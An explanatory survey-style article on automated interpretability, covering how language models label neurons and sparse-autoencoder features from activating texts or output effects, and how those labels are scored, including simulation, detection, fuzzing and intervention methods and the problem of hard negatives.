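# Using language models to describe what latent representations encode

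## Latent representations and what it means to describe one in words

A neural network takes in text, an image or a protein sequence as a list of numbers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer's numbers become the output. A latent representation is a list of numbers, or vector, that encodes what the network has computed about an input partway through this process. These vectors contain a great deal of information, but people cannot read them.

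Since about 2023, researchers have been asking large language models to describe in plain English what such a vector captures. The target model is the one whose representations researchers want to understand, and the describer is the language model that writes the description. They may be copies of the same model. The hard part is knowing when to believe the description, because language models write fluent prose whether or not they have evidence for what they say.

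### From tokens to vectors

Most target models in this research are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The usual description of these layers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. It never overwrites them, but it can effectively delete an earlier contribution by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream.

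A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" can pick up something from "river" one word earlier. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole process as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at one position after layer n is

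hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the starting vector and a and m are what each layer's attention and MLP added. After the last layer the network converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the set of values that a network's internal units take on one input, usually at one layer and one token. A 50-layer model produces 50,000 residual-stream vectors for a 1,000-token prompt, so anyone who wants a description first has to choose which vector to describe. Each vector has from hundreds of numbers in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one.

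The word "embedding" usually means a vector that stands for a whole item, such as a word, a film or a protein. Some papers also use it for the residual stream, which causes confusion.

### Neurons, directions and features

The obvious place to look for meaning is a single neuron, which is one of the intermediate numbers inside the MLP. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its value on an input is positive. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. A short label for such a neuron is either wrong or useless.

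Single numbers in the residual stream mean even less. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the entire space and adjusted the weights that read from and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. If the residual stream carries meaning, it does so in directions, which are fixed proportions across all the coordinates.

In a toy example, suppose an activation is h = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 1.1) and the direction d₁ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) goes with text about cooking. We measure how far h points in that direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.55 = 1.3. The same calculation gives −0.3 for an activation from a passage on tax law, say (0.1, 0.6, −0.3, 0.2). The direction easily separates the two activations, even though no single coordinate stands for cooking.

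Suppose a second direction, d₂ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), corresponds to polite requests. The same sum gives 0.7 for h. Adding 1.3 times d₁ to 0.7 times d₂ gives (1.0, −0.3, 0.3, 1.0), which differs from h by only 0.1 in each coordinate, so "a polite request about cooking" is a decent summary of h.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this on a large scale, except that it has to find the directions itself. It learns a big dictionary of them, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few. Its training minimises

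‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, each z is the amount of one feature, and λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. The dictionary can be much larger than the space it lives in. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks pack in more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

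Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in that formula requires features to be recognisable to a person. Training produces a numbered list of directions, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents. The same is true of neurons. A "unit" is a single neuron or SAE feature that can be given a label.

For years people did the labelling by hand. Around 2015, researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. This was informative but very slow. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023, started from the premise that manual inspection "doesn't scale well". GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, and SAEs can have millions of features, too many for anyone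 to read through, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes. An older shortcut was the probe, a small classifier that learns to read one chosen property from activations, but a probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. A language model can go through the examples quickly and write whatever phrase seems to fit. However, Barez and colleagues point out that human investigators make somewhat independent mistakes, while a single model carries its systematic errors into every unit it labels.

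### Labelling a unit, describing an activation

Describing a representation can mean either of two tasks, which require different evidence. One is labelling a unit, which means stating what it does across many inputs. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each neuron of GPT-2 XL from texts on which that neuron fired strongly. Typical labels are "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s". In the toy case, labelling would mean finding that d₁ corresponds to cooking.

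A label is a general claim, so new texts can refute it. It is also ambiguous, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two possible meanings. The first is that the neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The second is the causal claim that the model uses the neuron to process the concept, so interfering with the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. A neuron could easily satisfy one without satisfying the other.

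Describing an activation means stating what one vector encodes, at one layer and one token of one input. In the toy case, the describer would receive the four numbers of h and produce "a polite request about cooking". Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, do this for residual-stream vectors and write several short paragraphs about each. Such a description makes no prediction about other texts, so it cannot be tested on fresh examples, which is the obvious way to test a label.

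The tasks sometimes overlap. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to label SAE features without example texts. The model's only evidence specific to a feature is the feature's direction vector.

### What a description might be about

When a language model processes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it produces an activation vector at the last token. A description of that vector could answer any of three questions, and a reader can easily mistake which one it answers.

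A description of a latent representation may accurately report what the input text said, for example that it mentioned Dallas, a state and a capital, but anyone with the prompt already knew that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use "privileged" only for information that is available from the model's internals but not from its input text or from questioning the model.

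Someone might recover "Texas" from the vector, though the word appears nowhere in the prompt, and perhaps also the sentence's language and approximate length. Probes test what can be recovered, but their results show less than they seem to. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They also distinguish a property that is encoded in a vector from one that can merely be computed from it. This distinction matters more when the tool reading the vector is more powerful, and a describer is far more powerful than a linear probe. If the vector contains only the word "Dallas", a language model that has learned some geography can still produce "Texas", even though the target model never took that step.

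To find out what information the target model uses, researchers have to intervene on it. Lindsey and colleagues did so in 2025 with a question of this kind on Claude Haiku 3.5, in an experiment that Šekrst and Geld recount. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". One weakness is that the features belonged to a more readable network built to imitate Claude, but the changed answer came from Claude itself. This is much better evidence that Claude uses a representation of Texas than decoding the word "Texas" from a vector would be.

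Models do not always use the information that a probe can recover from their representations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, reports one study in which interventions suggested that the model used what the probe had found. In another, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from the representations and concluded that probes do not always find what the model uses. When removing information changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may not have used that information or may have held a second copy elsewhere.

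### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of a model's decisions. For latent representations, a narrower definition of faithfulness is more useful, where a description is faithful if it reports what the representation encodes.

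A description can be right about the world but wrong about the vector it describes. In an invented example, a small target model has wrongly learned in training that Dallas is in Oklahoma. At the end of the Dallas prompt, its activation encodes Oklahoma more strongly than Texas, and its next words will be "Oklahoma City". A describer receives this activation and writes, "A geography question about Texas. Dallas points to Texas, so the answer being prepared is Austin." Most readers would accept this description because the geography is right and the prose is clear. But it misses the model's mistake, which is the one thing they could have learned from the vector.

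Asking people whether a description seems right does not test whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because it measures plausibility and because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as a test. A system could highlight random content words in the input when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but would misrepresent which parts of the input affected the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case, for example when it accompanies a prediction of reoffending that a judge relies on.

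However, they want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a simple yes or no, because any explanation is an approximation and loses something. This seems right for vectors, since a few sentences cannot capture everything in thousands of numbers. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may contain concepts with no natural human description.

### How a describer goes wrong

Errors in descriptions have three main sources.

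1. The describer works from unrepresentative evidence. OpenAI's researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and built each neuron's explanation from the 20 that activated it most, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. Suppose a neuron fires hardest on contracts but also, more weakly and far more often, on any numbered list. Its label will be about contracts.

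2. The describer falls back on its prior, meaning what it would write without seeing the representation. The Oklahoma case is an example. In controlled experiments Li and colleagues found that descriptions often reflected what the describer had learned in its own training, and not the knowledge of the target model.

3. The describer's training goal does not reward truth. Natural language autoencoders earn their reward when a second network can rebuild the vector from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, who developed the method, state openly that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to what the vector contains. Šekrst and Geld add that a text can identify a vector without describing it correctly, much as "Curly" can pick out a bald man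 if everyone calls him that.

Any of these can produce a hallucination, a claim that nothing in the representation supports. Several papers call this confabulation. Some hallucinations are easy to catch by checking the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. A false claim about the model's internal reasoning is harder to detect because there is no text to check it against.

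## Labelling a neuron or feature from the texts that activate it

The most common way to label a neuron or feature is to collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what they have in common. OpenAI introduced the method in May 2023, and most later work changes one step and keeps the rest. The model's only information about the neuron or feature is a handful of marked-up excerpts, so the choice of excerpts determines much of what the label can contain.

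### The pipeline

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which reuses OpenAI's code, describes the five steps of the original procedure in detail.

1. Run a corpus through the target model. OpenAI used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the training data of GPT-2 XL.
2. Record how strongly each neuron fires on each token.
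3. For each neuron, pick the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
4. Write these excerpts out as a list of tokens, each with its activation next to it.
5. Give the list to GPT-4, after a few worked examples, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.

Atkinson and Feucht's course notes give 50,000 texts and 20 excerpts. Lee and colleagues worked from the code, so their numbers are probably right.

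SAE features go through the same steps but are much more numerous. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (ICML 2025), Gonçalo Paulo and three colleagues labelled features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens. The describer, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with delimiters around the tokens on which the feature fired and the strength of each firing listed underneath. At these settings, a million labels would cost about $200.

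One feature fires on "return", on "back" in "circle back" and on "retreat". The describing model labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". A person would probably have written "going back". The model's label fits these excerpts, but it also covers "she walked to the shop", and nothing in the excerpts suggests that the feature fires there.

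A unit that never fires on the corpus gets no label. In the largest dictionary that Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma, which had 131,000 features, 15% of features never fired in 10 million tokens. That share fell to 1% when they switched to a corpus closer to the SAE's training data. Excerpts can also be too short to show what a feature responds to. If a feature responds to something 500 tokens earlier, a 32-token window won't contain it, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such features badly.

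### Choosing the evidence

A unit's behaviour should be clearest in the texts that activate it most strongly, but these are a tiny share of the texts on which it fires and may be unusual. Paulo and colleagues compared labels made from the strongest examples with labels made from a sample across the whole range of activation strengths.

For one Gemma feature, a label written from the strongest examples described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label written from a random sample of examples covered buffers and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A second language model used each label to guess which texts the feature fires on, and was right 74% of the time with the first label and 93% with the second. Even the second label seems to miss the pattern, because the feature's examples also include buffets, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon and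 the word "rebuffs", which suggests that the feature fires on the letters "buff" whatever they mean. A describer asked what a set of texts has in common tends to look for a shared topic, which these texts don't have.

Sampling widely can also produce a worse label. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 89%. The random sample led to a confused label about words that come before or after prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, where guessing would score about 50%. Across several hundred features, wide sampling scored slightly higher on average, but there were large differences in both directions between individual features. Showing more examples improved the scores a little, up to about 40 examples.

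The format of the excerpts matters mainly for weak describers. OpenAI's format put an activation value after every token, which made the prompt long and the text hard to follow. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats. The best one gave the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens that strongly activated the neuron, and it used 959 tokens per neuron, compared with 2,338 for OpenAI's. Five of the researchers rated the labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. The average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but was about 4.4 for both formats when GPT-4 wrote them.

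Recent results suggest that the excerpts now limit the quality of labels more than the describer's ability does. In 2023 OpenAI found that labels improved with the size of the describer but that GPT-4 still did worse than people. Two years later Paulo and colleagues found little difference between labels from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human, although they had tuned their prompt for Llama. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated several candidate labels for a neuron, scored them against its real activations, and used the best ones to train a small describer with 8 billion parameters. On automated metrics its labels were about as good as a human expert's.

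Different language models and prompts can produce different labels for the same neuron or feature. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website that collects labels, has two for one SAE feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "John". OpenAI's o4-mini, given a different prompt, wrote that it fires on "John" and close variants such as "Johnson" in a list of proper names. The second label adds the claims that the feature fires on variants and that it fires in lists of names, and either could be false even if the first label is true.

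### Too broad, too narrow, or missing a meaning

EleutherAI, the research group behind the 2025 pipeline, illustrates the two basic errors with a feature that fires on the word "stop" in certain contexts. The label "the word stop" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers nearly every text that activates the feature, but low precision because it also covers many that don't. The label "stop, but only after don't" could be too narrow. If the feature also fires on "stop" after "won't", for example, the label has high precision but low recall.

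Overly broad labels were a problem from the start. OpenAI's list of credits names Leo Gao as the first to notice that the explanations were too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found the same fault in even OpenAI's best-rated labels. The neuron failed to fire in about a third of the cases where it should have fired according to its label.

The main reason is that the describer sees little negative evidence. In the standard pipeline, every excerpt activates the unit, so the only negative evidence is the unmarked words around the marked ones. Five excerpts with "stop" marked could come from a neuron that fires on every "stop" or from one that fires on "stop" only after a particular word. To tell these apart, the describer would need texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the neuron.

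Random texts that don't activate the feature are little use for this, because most of them won't contain the word at all. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the contrasting texts from other features with similar directions. This is a demanding comparison, and they cite work showing that a significant fraction of existing labels cannot distinguish a feature from its near neighbours.

The pipeline can also miss a meaning completely. For example, one neuron's label covers contracts but leaves out the numbered lists on which the neuron fires more weakly. Adding the weaker excerpts does not solve this because, as Feldhus and Kopf point out, most methods give each neuron exactly one description. A describer that receives both contracts and lists has to cover them with one phrase, such as "text with a formal structure". This is probably worse than leaving the lists out, because the label is too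 vague for anyone to tell what went wrong.

### Labels from what a unit makes the model write

Even a perfect account of when a unit fires would leave out what the firing does. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 with the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make later layers start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and it would fire on the same texts in either case.

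*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying the feature made the model write more about war. Either observation alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature contributes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

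They propose two ways to give a describer the output half. The first takes the matrix that turns the model's final vector into next-token scores and applies it to a feature's direction v:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where W is that matrix, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it, and w contains one number per token. The describer receives the 50 tokens with the highest numbers, which the feature promotes, and the 50 with the lowest, which it suppresses. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no corpus. However, it treats the feature as if it went straight to the output, and ignores whatever later layers do with it.

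In the second method, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random prompts with the feature forced to a high value, and measured the average change in each token's score. The describer then labelled the feature from the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most. Because this is an intervention, it includes the effect of later layers.

They compared both output-based methods with the usual one, which uses activating texts, on neurons and SAE features from several models. Labels from activating texts were better at predicting what makes a feature fire, but labels from outputs were better, often by a wide margin, at predicting what happens when someone amplifies it. Giving the describer both kinds of evidence, or joining the separate labels end to end, generally did best on both tests. Having a language model merge the labels into one summary gave worse results.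 Output labels also suggested texts to try on features that researchers had considered dead because no text had ever activated them, and some of those texts made the features fire.

Some units are much easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. It fires wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next. To describe those texts, a describer would have to work out what the model is about to write, which means approximating most of the computation that led to the feature. The feature is easy to describe from a list of the words it promotes.

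### Several labels, or stricter ones

For a unit with several meanings the obvious repair is several labels. PRISM, a 2025 method by Kopf and colleagues, does this for neurons and SAE features. *NeuronScope* (2026) first splits the texts that activate a neuron into groups, one for each concept, and then looks for the best label for each group separately:

Eₖ* = the label E with the highest Score(E, Dₖ)

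Here Dₖ is the k-th group of texts, and the score measures how well a label predicts the neuron's activation on texts the describer was not given. Contracts and numbered lists would go into separate groups, so no single phrase would have to cover both.

The difficulty is then in grouping the texts, because someone has to decide how different two sets must be to count as two concepts. The "buff" feature could be described as five concepts (buffers, buffets, enthusiasts, a goalkeeper and a vampire slayer) or as one string of letters, and the second description is surely better.

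Another fix is to restrict how the describer can write labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses patterns in a small structured language instead of free prose. A pattern can specify an exact string or a group of words with related meanings, and can limit either to a certain context. This makes it easy to write "the letters buff" and hard to write something like "concepts relating to transition in various contexts", which sounds informative but rules out almost nothing. However, a unit whose behaviour doesn't fit the language can't get an accurate label.

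### Agents that test rival labels

A person studying a neuron would test the first plausible description by writing new sentences and checking whether the neuron fires on them. OpenAI tried a simple version of this in 2023. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to a label, then revised the label when given the real activations, which raised scores.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system built around this loop. The system keeps several candidate labels for a feature at once. For each candidate, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched prompts that should not, then runs them through the target model and records the activations. The second set provides negative evidence, which the standard pipeline lacks. The system then ranks the candidates on seven measures,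 examines where they did badly, and proposes revisions.

In one of their examples, the describer had labelled a Gemma feature as expressions of "knowledge and understanding" about technology and troubleshooting, working from the texts that activated it most strongly. The agent found that the feature responded mainly to informal French. Modern language models read French about as easily as English, so the describer had presumably summarised what the texts were about and overlooked the language they were in. One pair of prompts with the same content in French and in English is enough to expose this kind of mistake.

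The overall win rates are weaker evidence for the method than the French case, because each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. A revision came first for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet running the loop, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini.

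The agent can also report that no single label works. For another feature, the label "coding snippets and equations" and a label about medical research did about equally well, so the system flagged the feature as having several meanings and reported the competing labels.

This kind of testing is expensive. A similar workflow in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, about 2,000 to 8,500 times as much as the 2025 pipeline. At that rate, a million features would cost at least $390,000. For now, agents make more sense for a few hundred features of particular interest than for a whole dictionary.

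### The return to neurons in 2026

Researchers adopted SAEs largely because single neurons seemed too muddled to label. Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's 2023 study, disputed this view of neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in large models are understandable as they are.

The following month the interpretability company Goodfire, where Cammarata now works, published measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. They traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped its firings by the job they perform. Most neurons had one job, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Research agents then ran experiments on the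 neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell texts on which the neuron fires from random texts, and was right 95% of the time.
- The team switched the neuron off and substituted activations predicted from the description. For strong firings, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
- A model used the description to write new texts, some of which made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

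The 95% result is the least impressive of the three, because a label that names roughly the right topic will pass a comparison with random text. The other two tests are harder. To predict activations token by token, a description must be right about where a neuron fires and how strongly, and few people would expect a vague label to produce record activations.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If this holds generally, it weakens the case against labelling units from their strongest examples, since the weak activations that such labels miss would have little effect on the model's predictions. But it may not hold for other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that these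 sparsity figures come from a single model, and repeats the measurement on 23. To stay within the same rise in error, the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, compared with 7.8% for Goodfire's model. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total.

Later in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by two researchers at Anthropic (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. Whatever makes a neuron fire, it adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" as the next word, both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about who wrote the Gospel of John. Judged from the texts that activate it alone, it would look like a typical polysemantic neuron.

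The automated label for this neuron, from the database Choi and colleagues released, does not mention John. The label describes when the neuron activates, and the word a neuron helps to produce need not appear in the text before it. A better describer given the same excerpts might still have missed the connection to John, but a list of the tokens the neuron promotes would probably have made it obvious.

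Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure counts individual firings, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A neuron can add one thing when its activation is positive and the opposite when it is negative. The "John" neuron has its effect when its activation is negative. Still, some neurons that researchers have called polysemantic may do one simple thing in many different contexts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap choose neurons by both their triggers and their outputs, and use them to detect harmful text.

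## How such labels are scored, and what a high score leaves open

If a label is right, someone who has read only the label should be able to predict which texts make the neuron or feature fire. Most scoring methods test this with a second language model, the grader, which is often another copy of the describer. The grader makes predictions from the label and some texts, and a program compares those predictions with the target model's real activations.

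A high score means the predictions made from the label were right on the test texts. A label with a high score can still be badly wrong about the unit, usually because the right label would have led to the same predictions on those texts.

### Simulation

OpenAI scored its 2023 labels by simulation. GPT-4 read a label and a text and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations p:

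r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The sums run over all the tokens, and ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

In an invented example, a unit fires only on the word "Tuesday" and has the label "names of weekdays". The sentence "The bins go out on Tuesday, not on Thursday" has ten tokens, counting the comma. The real activation is 8 on "Tuesday" and 0 everywhere else, but a grader that follows the label predicts 10 on both "Tuesday" and "Thursday". The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 0.67. On a sentence that mentions Tuesday and no other day, it is 1.

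Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons, out of 307,200, whose labels scored at least 0.8, and found most of those neurons uninteresting. Each score came from only ten texts, five that contained the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. This mixture, known as top-and-random sampling, became standard because simulation takes a lot of compute, but it turned out to be the weakest part of the design.

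OpenAI's second method was ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It replaces the target model's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's behaviour changes.

### Detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues report in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a given SAE feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. They argue that a label is mostly adequate if it predicts whether the feature activates at all, even if it gets the strength wrong. They therefore treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier and propose four scores that take less compute.

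- Detection: the grader receives the label and five excerpts at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for each according to whether the feature fires anywhere in it. The score is the share of correct answers.
- Fuzzing: each excerpt has some tokens marked. In some excerpts these are the tokens on which the feature fires, and in others they are not. The grader judges whether the marking is correct.
- Surprisal: a language model works out how probable an excerpt x is after reading the label z, and again after reading the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences", z₀. The difference is log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀). A good label should help more with excerpts that activate the feature than with excerpts that don't.
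- Embedding: a small model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each excerpt into vectors. Excerpts that activate the feature should have vectors closer to the label's.

Surprisal and embedding scoring give each excerpt a number instead of a yes or no, so they score a label by AUROC. This is the probability that a random excerpt that activates the feature gets a higher number than a random excerpt that does not. Guessing gives 0.5.

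Detection needs one digit of output for a 32-token excerpt, while simulation needs 32 numbers. Embedding is faster still because the model generates no text. But these faster scores are poor substitutes for one another. Across 600 features, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.20 for surprisal. One reason the scores differ is that a label can name the right token but miss the context that matters, so it may do well at fuzzing and worse at detection.

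Paulo and colleagues tested their pipeline on more than 500 features. For each feature, they used 100 excerpts that activated it (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 that did not. The table gives median scores.

| Labels for | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B (32 strongest per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
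| Features of an untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The medians hide a wide spread. A quarter of the Gemma features scored below 0.63 on detection, which is not far above guessing.

The grader's ability also affects these scores. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters graded labels written by the 70-billion-parameter model, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69. When the smaller model wrote the labels and the larger one graded them, the median was 0.70. A low score can therefore result from a bad label or a weak grader, and the score alone doesn't show which.

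### Intervention scoring

All of these scores test a label against the texts that activate a feature, so they are a poor test of a label that describes what the feature makes the model write. For example, the label for the Gemma feature that promotes words about reputation scored only 0.6 on detection.

Intervention scoring handles such features. The target model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A language model then reads each continuation and works out how probable the label is as a description of it:

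S = average of log p(z | amplified text) − average of log p(z | normal text)

Here z is again the label. Paulo and colleagues used 30 prompts per feature and continuations of up to eight tokens. A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature easy to describe, since the model may end up repeating one word, so they compared features only at equal strength. They measured strength by the average KL divergence, which measures how far the intervention shifts next-token probabilities.

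SAE features had higher intervention scores than random ones, especially when the interventions were strong. Many features that looked uninterpretable by the other scores had labels that did well on this one. A low detection score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no simple description.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Suppose a unit fires only on "Tuesday", but its label is "names of weekdays". To score the label, a grader uses it to predict which of 20 texts activate the unit. Ten contain "Tuesday" and activate it. The other ten are random, and none happens to mention a weekday. The grader predicts activation for the first ten and not for the rest, so the label scores 100%.

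If we keep the unit and its label the same but replace the random texts with ten that mention Monday, Wednesday, Thursday or Friday, the grader follows the label and predicts that the unit fires on all 20 texts. The unit fires on only ten, so the label scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

A larger random sample does little to help. If a fraction q of all texts would expose the mistake, the chance that a sample of k random texts contains at least one of them is

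1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 1%, ten random texts have about a 10% chance of including one that exposes the mistake, and a single such text would lower the score only to 95%. Many features respond to things much rarer than weekdays. If only one text in 10,000 would expose the mistake, a sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including one.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues made this argument about OpenAI's scores in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They imagined a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Five random texts are very unlikely to include "2001", so the label will probably get a perfect score. They also found a real neuron much like the one in the weekday example. GPT-4 had labelled it "days of the week", with a score of at least 0.8. In their test sentences, it fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired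 in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Texts that nearly fit the label but don't activate the unit are called hard negatives. When EleutherAI drew them from texts that activate features with similar directions, detection accuracy fell from more than 80% to roughly chance. This drop somewhat overstates how poorly the labels distinguish similar features, because such features often activate on the same texts and EleutherAI did not filter these out.

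### What happens with rare concepts

Huang and colleagues measured how wrong OpenAI's best labels were, using a sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence containing each one, and they checked whether the neuron fired on those sentences. They then searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the label.

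Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so the labels missed half of the firings. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Randomly paired labels and neurons got zero, so the labels did contain information. But among these 300, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). The simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation, but someone picking the best labels would be choosing from that range.

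The scoring formula matters as well as the texts. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 formulas through two simple tests. Both started from a correct label, written as a list of the inputs that fit the concept. The missing-labels test randomly deleted half of these inputs, making the label too narrow. The extra-labels test added random inputs until the list was twice as long, making the label too broad. Both changes damage the label badly, so any reasonable score should fall. A formula passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units.

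Plain accuracy failed both tests, and only five metrics passed them: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either).

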